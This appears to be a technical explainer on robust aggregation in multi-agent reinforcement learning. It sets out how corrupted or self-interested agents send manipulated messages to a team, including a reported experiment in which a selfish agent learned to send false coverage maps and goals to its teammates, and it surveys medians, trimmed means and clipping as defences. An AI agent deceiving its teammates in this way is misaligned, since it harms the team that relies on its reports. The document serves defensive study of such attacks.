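# Robust aggregation of teammate messages: medians, trimmed means, clipping and attention discounting

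## How teammates' messages are combined, and what one corrupted sender can do

Robust aggregation means combining many numerical inputs so that a few bad ones cannot control the result. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents (simulated cars at a junction, say, or drones surveying a field) learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent observes only its own surroundings, so the agents also learn to send one another messages, which are vectors of numbers about what they observe. A receiver may get a dozen messages at once and has to combine them into one vector before it can act. It usually takes a plain or weighted average, but a single bad input can move an average to any value. Medians, trimmed means, clipping and discounted attention are attempts to limit that influence.

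### From observation to action

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, one of the simplest models of this kind, and tested it on a simulated traffic junction. Up to ten cars cross a 14-by-14 grid. Each car sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it and chooses gas or brake at every step.

At each step, a small neural network in each car, the encoder, turns the car's observation into a vector called the message embedding, which the car broadcasts to the others. Each car passes the messages it receives to an aggregator, a function that returns a single vector. The car's policy, another neural network, takes this vector and the car's own encoding and outputs a probability for each action. The car draws an action from these probabilities, and the simulation moves to the next step.

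CommNet's aggregator is the plain average. With $J$ cars on the grid, and $h_i$ for the vector that car $i$ sends, car $j$ works with

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{i \neq j} h_i .$$

The agents learn what their messages mean during training. Because the average is differentiable, the training signal passes through it from the receiver's policy to the senders' encoders, and the two adjust to each other. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues probed a trained team, they found clusters of message vectors that a car sent whenever it stood on particular cells. These messages coincided with the other car braking where the two might collide. With the simplest type of network, communication cut the share of episodes with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2%. But a policy that has learned to brake on such a vector will presumably also brake on a forged one.

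An average gives every sender the same weight, which is wasteful when only one of them has anything relevant to report. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the equal weights with attention. Each message now has two parts: a signature $k_i$ of 16 numbers, which encodes the kind of agent the message is for, and a value $v_i$ of 32 numbers, which carries the content. Receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state. The attention weight of sender $i$ depends on how well query and signature match:

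$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the signature. The exponential keeps every weight above zero, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. In a search task on a grid of coloured shapes, an agent looking for blue began to attend to a teammate just as that teammate passed a blue patch. The signature probably encoded the colour, and the value probably encoded the coordinates. On a harder junction with up to 20 cars, TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% of episodes with one round of messages and 97.1% with two, compared with 78.9% for CommNet. A corrupted sender can exploit this weighting because its own signature helps set the weight.

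CommNet and TarMAC are old for this field, but recent papers still use them as reference points. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes CommNet as the foundation for later communication methods, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives TarMAC as an example of targeted communication.

The teams in these experiments are small and the messages short. CommNet used 128 numbers per message for five agents in a lever-pulling game, and 50 for junctions with up to 5, 10 or 20 cars and for combat teams of 3, 5 or 10. TarMAC's teams ranged from 3 predators in a hunting game to 20 cars. On the hard junction, Das and colleagues found that a message value of one number did almost as well as one of 64. A receiver therefore combines roughly two to twenty vectors, so one corrupted teammate supplies a large part of its input, such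 as a fifth when five messages arrive.

### The corrupted sender

Suppose a receiver gets $n$ messages and an attacker chooses $f$ of them. The senders of those $f$ messages are corrupted. The others are honest, meaning only that they send whatever their trained encoders output. Corruption happens after training and does not change the honest agents' weights. The receiver does not know which senders are corrupted.

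Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, describe the bad agents as "unknown", so the team cannot train against their behaviour, and "anonymous", so the team can identify them only by the content of their messages. Detection is even harder in the model that Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) use in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, because an agent under the attacker's control keeps its old action policy and changes only what it sends. They also assume that corrupted agents do not coordinate, because they fear being exposed. Much of the theory behind robust aggregation makes the more pessimistic assumption that corrupted agents collude.

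In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) study a different attacker, one who intercepts messages on their way to a single victim and perturbs some of them, keeping each within a set distance of the original. This attacker has full knowledge of the victim's network and can target different senders' messages at each step. Message authentication would stop much of this tampering, but it would not stop a corrupted sender, whose false messages carry valid credentials. Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022) also distinguish between a spoofed channel and an attacked robot in *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*.

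When an aggregator works on one step at a time, a receiver is no worse off if an attacker alters two of ten messages in transit than if two of the ten senders are corrupted. The difference matters a good deal for any rule that records each sender's past reliability, because an attacker on the channel can ruin an honest teammate's record.

### Moving the average

Let the first $n-1$ senders be honest, with messages $m_1, \dots, m_{n-1}$, and let the last one send $x$. If the attacker wants the average to equal some target vector $u$, two lines are enough:

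$$a = \tfrac{1}{n}\left(m_1 + \dots + m_{n-1} + x\right),$$

$$x = n\,u - (m_1 + \dots + m_{n-1}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; a = u .$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when an output is a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, a single bad input can cancel out the honest ones and force the output to any vector. TarMAC's weights vary with the signatures, but they stay the same if a corrupted sender changes only its value and leaves its signature alone. That sender can then force the output to any vector in the same way.

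Suppose there are four honest messages, whose entries are standard normal (mean zero, standard deviation one), and one corrupted message. In some coordinate the honest values might be 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.1. To push the average of all five to 10, the attacker sends 49.6. An attacker who cannot read the honest messages can do almost as well by sending 50. The average is then 10 plus one fifth of the honest sum, an error with a standard deviation of only 0.4. The median of the five values is 0.4 in both cases, and it stays there however far the attacker raises the corrupted value.

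An attacker who controls the average does not necessarily control the agent's action. The policy also receives the agent's own observation, and an average far outside the training range may cause erratic behaviour instead of what the attacker intended. A value of 49.6 is also easy to spot when the others are near zero. A competent attacker would want a subtler attack, and how far it can refine one depends on what it knows.

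### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Mitchell and colleagues sort non-cooperative agents by their knowledge of the team:

- A faulty agent has no aim. Its messages are simply wrong.
- A naive attacker knows the team's encoder and policy, and knows how the aggregator treats ordinary messages. It optimizes its messages to manipulate the team but makes no attempt to evade detection.
- A cautious attacker knows that there may be some check, without knowing the details. It therefore keeps its messages within the range that honest teammates normally send, which makes this an in-range attack.
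- An omniscient attacker knows the exact defence and optimizes directly against it.

They measured the harm on an image task. Six agents each observe a 9-by-9 patch of a 32-by-32 picture and pool their messages to decide whether it shows an airplane or an automobile. With no attacker and no defence, the agents were right 75.0% of the time. One faulty agent brought that down to 74.2%, hardly a dent. One naive attacker brought it down to 50.2%, which is coin-tossing. (With no defence to know about, the omniscient attacker is the same as the naive one.)

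The cautious attacker, which stayed within the normal range, brought accuracy down to 54.9%. Its damage was fewer than five points short of the roughly 25 points the unrestricted attacker achieved. This is one toy task with one corrupted agent in six, and the proportions will differ elsewhere. Still, the result is evidence against relying only on throwing out absurd values, and it suggests that testing a team only against broken sensors hardly tests its robustness.

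### An early demonstration

The attackers in the image task trained specifically to do harm, but *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) had already shown that manipulative messages can arise without that aim. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team on a grid world, then replaced one agent with a self-interested one that earned reward only for itself. They trained this agent while holding the other agents' policies fixed. The team combined its messages through a graph neural network, in which each agent takes weighted sums over the neighbours within communication range.

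In the first of three tasks, six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 map, and only the first visit to a cell earned a reward. The second was similar, except that only cells in the right half of the map counted. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals in a cramped 12-by-12 warehouse where no two could share a cell. Blumenkamp and Prorok ran each task with the self-interested agent sending messages and again with it silent, because its selfish actions would cause some of the harm even without false messages. The table gives average returns per agent over 100 episodes.

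| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Teammates, selfish agent silent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Teammates, selfish agent sending | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, sending | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Teammates after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Sending messages raised the selfish agent's own return by 128%, 229% and 112%. The last gain, in path planning, is the least certain because the silent agent's return varied widely between episodes (a standard deviation of 19.8 around a mean of 17.8). The teammates' losses in that task are clearer. They did almost as well as before when the selfish agent was silent, but lost more than two thirds of their return once it could send messages.

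To find out what the selfish agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The decoder returned roughly what the cooperative agents had observed, but it returned false coverage maps and goals for the selfish agent. The manipulation disappeared when the selfish agent had nothing to gain from it. When that agent was alone in one half of a divided map and its teammates were in the other, its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

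Xue and colleagues describe the attack as random noise, inefficient because nobody designed it, and point out that the only defence offered was retraining. "Random noise" seems an unfair description of messages that an agent optimized over up to 40 million training steps. Their point about retraining is good, though. The teammates recovered most of their losses in all three tasks, but only by training further with that particular agent. A team that meets a corrupted sender at run time can't do this, so it needs an aggregator that already limits the damage.

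### Where the remedies come from

Most of the candidate aggregators were developed for another purpose. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning for training one shared model on data that never leave people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices. Each device improves the model on its own data and returns only the update, and the server averages the updates. The paper mentions devices that send corrupted updates but treats them as out of scope.

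Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to a server that averages gradients (the directions in which to adjust a model) from $n$ workers. Up to $f$ of the workers may be Byzantine, and these know everything about the system and can collude.

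Researchers have since proposed replacing the server's average with other rules, including the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. *ByzFL* (2025) notes that many of these rules are inspired by classical robust statistics. They generally need an honest majority. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition $n > 2f$, which allows at most two corrupted messages out of five.

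Message embeddings are vectors, as gradients are, so a median is computed the same way for both. *ByzFL* offers its software for use "beyond FL, wherever robust aggregation is needed". However, the guarantees of Byzantine-robust learning extend to a receiver of teammate messages only if their premises hold there too. Blanchard and colleagues, for instance, assume that all honest workers send independent estimates of the same gradient, whereas two cars on opposite sides of a junction have no single quantity to estimate.

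## Median and trimmed mean: what they guarantee

The most basic guarantee of the median and the trimmed mean applies even to those two cars, because it depends only on how many numbers the attacker supplies, whatever the numbers mean. Both rules sort the numbers, and an attacker who supplies fewer than half of them cannot push the middle of the sorted list outside the range of the honest values. It is less clear how much this helps a receiver, since the middle of the list may be some distance from the average that its policy learned to use.

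### The two rules

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define both rules one coordinate at a time. Suppose $n$ messages arrive, and let $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ be their entries in one coordinate, sorted from smallest to largest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest values and averages the rest:

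$$\mathrm{trmean}_b = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{n-b} v_{(j)}, \qquad 0 \le b < \frac{n}{2}.$$

The trimmed mean is the plain average when $b = 0$, and the median when $n$ is odd and $b = (n-1)/2$. Choosing $b$ in advance requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted senders, while the median has no parameter to set.

### Why the output stays in the honest range

Suppose $f$ of the $n$ values are corrupted, with $f < n/2$. The median is the middle value if $n$ is odd and the average of the two middle values if $n$ is even. Counting itself, each middle value has at least $n/2$ values at or below it and at least $n/2$ at or above it. Both counts exceed $f$, so each group includes at least one honest value. Every middle value therefore lies between the smallest and largest honest values, and so does the median.

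Suppose the trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values, and at most $f \le b$ values are corrupted. Any surviving value and the $b$ values dropped from the top make $b+1$ values, all at least as large as the survivor. At most $b$ of them are corrupted, so at least one is honest, and the survivor is no larger than the largest honest value. By the same argument with the values dropped from the bottom, it is no smaller than the smallest honest value. Every survivor therefore lies between the smallest and largest honest values, and so does their average.

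Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, prove a sharper version. If $h_{(1)} \le \dots \le h_{(n-f)}$ are the honest values in order, then

$$h_{(k-f)} \le v_{(k)} \le h_{(k)} \qquad \text{for } f < k \le n-f .$$

Adding $f$ corrupted values can shift an honest value's position in the sorted list by at most $f$ places. For example, if one corrupted value joins the honest values −1.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the median is the third smallest of the five, so it must lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

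The argument treats each coordinate separately, so the corrupted entries can come from different senders in different coordinates. An attacker who flips bits on a radio channel might corrupt one teammate's first entry and another's second, and the guarantee would still hold as long as more than half the entries in each coordinate are uncorrupted.

A corrupted value can still survive trimming, and can even be the only value left. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, describe a case with three workers in which the corrupted value lies between the two honest ones. Trimming one value from each end then removes both honest values and keeps the corrupted one. This does little harm if the honest values are close together and a lot if they are far apart.

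The output can also be a vector that no honest teammate would send. If there is no attacker and three honest agents send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Every entry is within the honest range, but the median has discarded what the agents reported.

### Breakdown point, and the case of two neighbours

The breakdown point of an aggregator is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its output arbitrarily far. It is $1/n$ for the plain average, $(b+1)/n$ for the trimmed mean, and $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. With five messages, these are one fifth for the average, two fifths for the trimmed mean with $b = 1$, and three fifths for the median.

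With two neighbours, one of them corrupted, neither rule helps, because both return the plain average and the corrupted neighbour can move that to any value. The median of two numbers is their average, and the trimmed mean can't remove any values because $b$ must be less than one.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that no aggregator can bound its error in terms of the honest spread unless $n > 2f$. To prove this for two messages, suppose one neighbour sends 0, the other sends 1, and only one is honest. If the first is honest, the honest spread is zero, so the output has to be 0. If the second is honest, the output has to be 1. The receiver sees the same two numbers in both cases, so no rule can give the required output in both.

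The result rules out a guarantee that covers every attack, but a rule may still withstand some attacks. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports experiments in which two of four participants sabotaged the training and half of the standard robust rules failed.

A receiver with two neighbours can add a third vector that it trusts, its own encoding, which CommNet leaves out of the average. This gives $n = 3$, and the median of the three lies between the receiver's own values and those of the honest neighbour. How useful this is depends on how similar those two are.

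### Five messages in one coordinate

When the guarantee holds, the honest values limit how far one corrupted message can move the output. Suppose the attacker sends $x$ in one coordinate, where the four honest messages have standard normal entries with sorted values $h_{(1)} \le \dots \le h_{(4)}$. The median equals $x$ clipped to the interval from $h_{(2)}$ to $h_{(3)}$. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ is the average of $h_{(2)}$, $h_{(3)}$, and $x$ clipped to the interval from $h_{(1)}$ to $h_{(4)}$. Raising $x$ above $h_{(4)}$ therefore has no further effect on either output.

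The remaining shift follows from the order statistics of the normal distribution, and the figures here are illustrative calculations. Among four standard normal values, the third smallest is 0.297 on average, and the largest is 1.029. An attacker who sends a huge $x$ makes the median equal to $h_{(3)}$, for an expected shift of about 0.30 standard deviations. The trimmed mean becomes the average of the top three honest values, and its expected shift is

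$$\frac{-0.297 + 0.297 + 1.029}{3} \approx 0.34 .$$

The plain average shifts by $x/5$, which has no limit.

The median looks slightly better on this measure, but the trimmed mean is typically closer to the average of the four honest values. Its root-mean-square distance from that average is 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the median, because it depends on three honest values and the median on only one. When all five values are honest, the plain average has the lowest variance, at 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the trimmed mean and 0.29 for the median.

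These shifts are all measured in standard deviations of the honest messages, so if the honest messages vary ten times as much, the attacker can move the output ten times as far.

### Error measured against the honest spread

Allouah and colleagues turn this scaling into a definition. An aggregator $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with average $\bar m_S$,

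$$\left\| F(m_1, \dots, m_n) - \bar m_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\| m_i - \bar m_S \right\|^2 .$$

$S$ stands for the set of honest senders. Since nobody knows who they are, the inequality has to hold for every set of that size. The squared error is then at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest messages from their mean. The definition doesn't involve gradients, probability or a common quantity to estimate, so it applies to message embeddings unchanged.

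Allouah and colleagues prove that the median satisfies the definition with $\kappa = 4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$, and the trimmed mean with $b = f$ does so with $\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. They also prove that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\frac{f}{n-2f}$. As the share of corrupted senders approaches zero, the trimmed mean's coefficient also approaches zero, while the median's approaches 4. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the same coefficient for the trimmed mean, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

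Those constants matter in a small team. With five messages and one corrupted, the formulas give $\kappa = 7.1$ for the median and 2.7 for the trimmed mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) instead uses the smallest $\kappa$ valid for a given rule, which is easy to find by hand for five messages. The worst case for the median is two honest values at −1, two at 1 and a corrupted value at 1. The median is then 1 and the honest average is 0, so $\kappa = 1$. The worst case for the trimmed mean is honest values of 0, 1, 1 and 1 with a large corrupted value, which gives $\kappa = 1/3$. This equals the lower limit, so no rule can do better here.

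| Five messages, one corrupted | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted messages the rule can tolerate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest expected shift | no limit | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Root-mean-square error under that attack | no limit | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| $\kappa$ from the general formula | none | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Smallest valid $\kappa$ | none | 1 | 1/3 |

Methods designed for large groups can even weaken the guarantee for small ones. To improve rules such as the median, Allouah and colleagues first replace each input with the average of its $n-f$ nearest inputs, counting itself. They prove that the combination has a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$, which is a strong guarantee when one worker in a hundred is corrupted. When one message in five is corrupted, the bound for the median is 16.2, which is weaker than the median's guarantee without the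 averaging step.

Yin and colleagues ask how much accuracy a trained model loses. They consider $m$ workers with $s$ data points each, of which a fraction $\alpha$ is corrupted. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on dimension, the error of the trained model is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}} \;\;\text{(trimmed mean)}, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}} + \frac{1}{s} \;\;\text{(median)}.$$

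For strongly convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), there is a proof that no algorithm can beat the trimmed mean's rate. The factor $1/\sqrt{s}$ measures how much one honest worker's gradient varies by chance. Attackers therefore add error that scales with their share of the group times the spread of the honest gradients, as in the five-message example. The median's error has an extra $1/s$ term because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. But the median's guarantee holds for gradients with heavier tails than the trimmed mean's proof allows.

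They also tested both rules on recognizing handwritten digits with 40 workers, two of which (5%) trained on false labels. Those two sent gradients of moderate size, so their messages did not stand out. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

More data per worker makes all these error terms smaller, because the honest workers' gradients are then closer together. A message embedding has no counterpart to $s$, because it describes a single observation.

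### Gradients, parameters and run-time messages

Researchers apply the same rules to gradients, to policy parameters that agents exchange during training, and to run-time messages. The case for them is strongest for gradients, because all honest workers are improving one model and each gradient is only a small step towards it. Allouah and colleagues can therefore bound the effect of aggregation errors on the trained model. They show that the squared gradient of the honest workers' loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that goes to zero as the number of training rounds grows, where $G^2$ bounds how much the honest gradients differ.

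A valid rule can still perform poorly. In one test by Xie and colleagues, 6 of 20 gradients were huge vectors pointing opposite to the sum of the correct gradients. Training with the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions, possibly because the shift left after trimming pointed the same way in every round.

Policy parameters are the weights of the agents' own networks. Decentralized training has no server, so each agent improves its weights locally and then combines them with those of its neighbours. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish attacks during training from attacks during execution and study the former. They note that trimming keeps the parameters bounded, but an attacker can still manipulate each one within an interval, and many small distortions can add up to a large error in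 the function the agents are learning.

*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) aggregates whole vectors instead of individual coordinates. The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The soft-medoid is a weighted average in which vectors far from the rest get exponentially less weight. Both have the same breakdown point as the median. The medoid is always one of the received vectors, so unlike the coordinate-wise median, it can't mix entries from different senders.

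In experiments by Bhowmick and colleagues, eight agents learned the same simulated control tasks in separate environments, and an attacker with full knowledge altered the parameters that one of them shared. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward with and without the attack, while the plain medoid deteriorated. But the two attacks targeted averaging and the median, and none was designed against the soft-medoid. The network was also so sparse that half of the neighbourhoods had only two members, counting the agent itself. The median of two values is their average, so the comparison put the median at a disadvantage. Bhowmick and colleagues note that their breakdown analysis shows only that parameters stay bounded, not that the agents perform well.

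*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) criticizes trimmed means on two grounds. First, each agent trims separately, so agent A may keep agent B's values while B discards A's. This asymmetry biases the average the agents are supposed to agree on. Second, corrupted values within the accepted range survive trimming and add further bias.

Lee and Panagou instead have every agent pass on the parameters it receives. A receiver gets copies of the same parameters by several routes, some two hops long, and accepts them only if enough copies are identical. If an attacker can alter at most $F$ transmissions per step and there are $r > 2F$ routes, the receiver can require $r - F$ identical copies, which is more than the attacker can forge. Lee and Panagou prove that, for linear models, training converges as it would without an attack. In a simulation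 of ten agents learning to form a circle, the method matched the reward of a team that was not under attack, while trimmed means ended with a lower reward.

The proof assumes that every agent is honest and only the links are under attack. A corrupted sender that sends the same false message to all its neighbours would pass the check, since all the copies agree. The complaint about asymmetry matters little for run-time messages, because receivers don't need to reach the same aggregate, but the complaint about values inside the accepted range applies in full.

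Run-time messages also have neither the common target that keeps honest gradients alike nor the parameter exchange that pulls agents' weights together. A message is useful precisely when it contains something that the receiver or the other senders did not observe. The receiver also acts on messages immediately, whereas a training algorithm can correct a poor step with later ones.

### The transfer argument

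The definition of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness has already moved beyond training. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it for inference, the stage at which finished models are in use. The transfer argument takes it one step further, to the messages that a trained team exchanges as it acts. It needs five premises:

1. Corrupted senders are a minority of those the receiver hears from.
2. Honest messages are alike, so the honest spread in each coordinate is small.
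3. The error stays small when summed over all dimensions of the message.
4. A small error in the aggregate cannot change the receiver's action much.
5. Errors do not build up from one step to the next.

If all five premises hold, a receiver with a robust aggregator acts almost as it would have without the attacker. The theorems rely on the first premise to limit the error to a multiple of the spread of the honest messages. The second and third are needed to make that limit small. The last two are needed to ensure that a small error in the aggregate causes only a small change in behaviour. The theory of training doesn't help with this step because it relies on a smooth loss function, while a policy can switch from gas to brake on a slight change of input.

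Wu and Shi show how much depends on the second premise. Suppose three workers report $-a$, 0 and $a$, and one of them is corrupted. The honest average is $-a/2$ if the corrupted worker is the one reporting $a$, and $a/2$ if it is the one reporting $-a$. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least $a/2$ in one of them, even though two of the three workers are honest.

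The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks because it must hold for each receiver at each step, rather than for the team as a whole. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training, where the median's protection depends on the corrupted share of the participants active in a given round. Suppose three of a receiver's nine teammates are corrupted, and at some step it hears from three of the nine at random. The probability that most of its inputs are corrupted is 19/84, or about 23%. Attackers who control moving robots can also create a corrupted majority deliberately, by gathering around one receiver until they outnumber its honest neighbours.

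## Clipping, M-estimators and the geometric median

The median and the trimmed mean cannot protect a receiver whose corrupted neighbours outnumber its honest ones. Clipping limits the size of each message separately before the receiver combines them, so the limit on one sender holds whatever the others send. It also acts on each message as a whole vector, while the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean sort the received values one coordinate at a time.

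### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens any vector longer than a threshold $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}_C(m) = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|m\|}\right) m .$$

Clipping at threshold $C$ shortens a message of length $3C$ to length $C$ and leaves messages shorter than $C$ unchanged. If the receiver averages $n$ clipped messages, each contributes a vector of length at most $C/n$.

However, clipping at a fixed threshold destroys $(f, \kappa)$-robustness even if a robust rule follows it, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*. Suppose all honest teammates send the same vector, of length 10, and $C = 2$. The honest spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly that vector. But clipping shortens the honest messages to length 2 before they reach the rule, so it returns a vector of length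 2. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest workers and three attackers, clipping at $C = 2$ worked against attackers that reversed the signs of their gradients, but failed against attackers that trained on false labels.

Shortening a gradient is fairly harmless because it only makes the training step smaller, without changing its direction. Shortening a message embedding is riskier because the origin is not a neutral value for messages. If a trained encoder normally outputs vectors near (5, 5), shrinking one towards the origin may produce a message unlike any in the policy's training data.

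### Centred clipping

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) clip towards a chosen point $v$, the centre, instead of towards zero. For messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ the aggregate is

$$a = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_j - v\|}\right)(m_j - v).$$

Each term of the sum points from the centre $v$ towards one message. Its length is the message's distance from $v$, but the factor shortens any term longer than $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$. A message equal to $v$ contributes nothing, so each sender can move the aggregate by at most $\tau/n$ from where it would be if they had sent $v$. This influence cap means that $f$ colluding senders can move the aggregate by at most $f\tau/n$.

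Suppose the centre is (0, 0), $\tau = 2$, and one of five senders transmits (100, 0). Clipping scales this message by 2/100 to (2, 0), so the sender contributes (0.4, 0) to the average instead of (20, 0). An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending (100, 0) rather than (2, 0). The median allows a similar shift in the five-message example, where an attacker can move it by 0.30 on average in each of two coordinates, a Euclidean distance of 0.42.

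The cap is weaker if the receiver uses attention. Each sender's attention weight then replaces $1/n$, so a corrupted sender that can raise its weight towards one can move the aggregate by almost $\tau$.

Unlike the median, centred clipping lets unusual messages affect the result. For the honest messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is zero, centred clipping with $v = 0$ and $\tau \ge 1$ returns the average. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same difference when training on digit images in which one digit made up half the data, a second digit a quarter, and so on. Even without attackers, median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, because they learned the two most common digits and ignored the rest. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way. In a team, the unusual message might come from the only car that can see a hazard.

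### Choosing the centre

The cap limits movement away from $v$, so it helps little if $v$ is far from the honest values. For example, suppose the honest values are 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.1, and a corrupted value is 49.6. With $\tau = 2$ and a centre of 0, the aggregate is 0.48. With a centre of 10, each honest value's difference from the centre is clipped to −2 and the corrupted value's to +2, so the aggregate is $10 - 6/5 = 8.8$. The receiver can repeat the calculation with the new aggregate as the centre, but it takes seven passes, including the first, to reach 1.6.

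By default, Karimireddy and colleagues make one pass and use the previous round's aggregate as the centre. They prove a bound for the case where a share $\delta \le 0.1$ of the inputs is corrupted and the honest ones are independent draws from one distribution. If $v_0$ is the starting centre and $\bar m$ the honest average, the expected squared error after $l$ passes is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l \; \mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar m\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2 ,$$

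where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. With one input in ten corrupted, each pass shrinks the first term by only 3%. One corrupted message in five is outside the theorem altogether, and the constant of 4000 makes the bound very loose. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants, and the rule did much better in practice. It gave the best results in almost all their tests on image recognition with 25 workers, of which 5 or 11 were corrupted.

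In training, successive gradients tend to be similar, so the last aggregate is a sensible centre for clipping. At a junction, the last aggregate may be out of date as soon as another car arrives, and an attacker can shift it gradually over many steps. The median of the current messages avoids both problems as long as most of them are honest.

The receiver can also use its own vector, which the attacker cannot alter. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) do this in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. Gossip is the repeated averaging of parameters between neighbours in decentralized training. In clipped gossip, worker $i$ replaces its parameters $x_i$ with

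$$\sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + \mathrm{clip}_{\tau}(x_j - x_i)\right),$$

where the weights $W_{ij}$ sum to one. In one test, five honest workers with similar data formed a ring, and 11 corrupted workers joined it so that one honest worker no longer had an honest majority around it. Training failed with the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but succeeded with clipped gossip.

Another test had no attackers. Ten workers had images of the digits 0 to 4, ten others had the digits 5 to 9, and a single link connected the groups. The trimmed mean and the geometric median treated messages sent over the link as outliers and discarded them, which kept accuracy at 50%. Clipped gossip did about as well as plain averaging.

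These results depend on repetition, because a clipped vector from the other group moves its receiver only slightly in one round. The test ran for 900 rounds, but a car at a junction has to act on one set of messages. The clipping centre is the car's own embedding, which describes what the car can see, so the messages farthest from it may be the most useful, and a small $\tau$ would discard most of their content. The vectors are also comparable only if all agents use the same encoder.

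### Choosing the threshold

A small $\tau$ restrains attackers but distorts honest messages. He and colleagues derive a value that balances the two. Clipping an honest message at distance $r$ from the centre shortens it by $r - \tau$, which is at most $r^2/\tau$. If $S$ is the weighted sum of the squared honest distances, the total distortion is therefore at most $S/\tau$. Corrupted senders with a combined weight of $\delta$ add at most $\delta\tau$. The total, $S/\tau + \delta\tau$, is smallest at

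$$\tau = \sqrt{S/\delta}.$$

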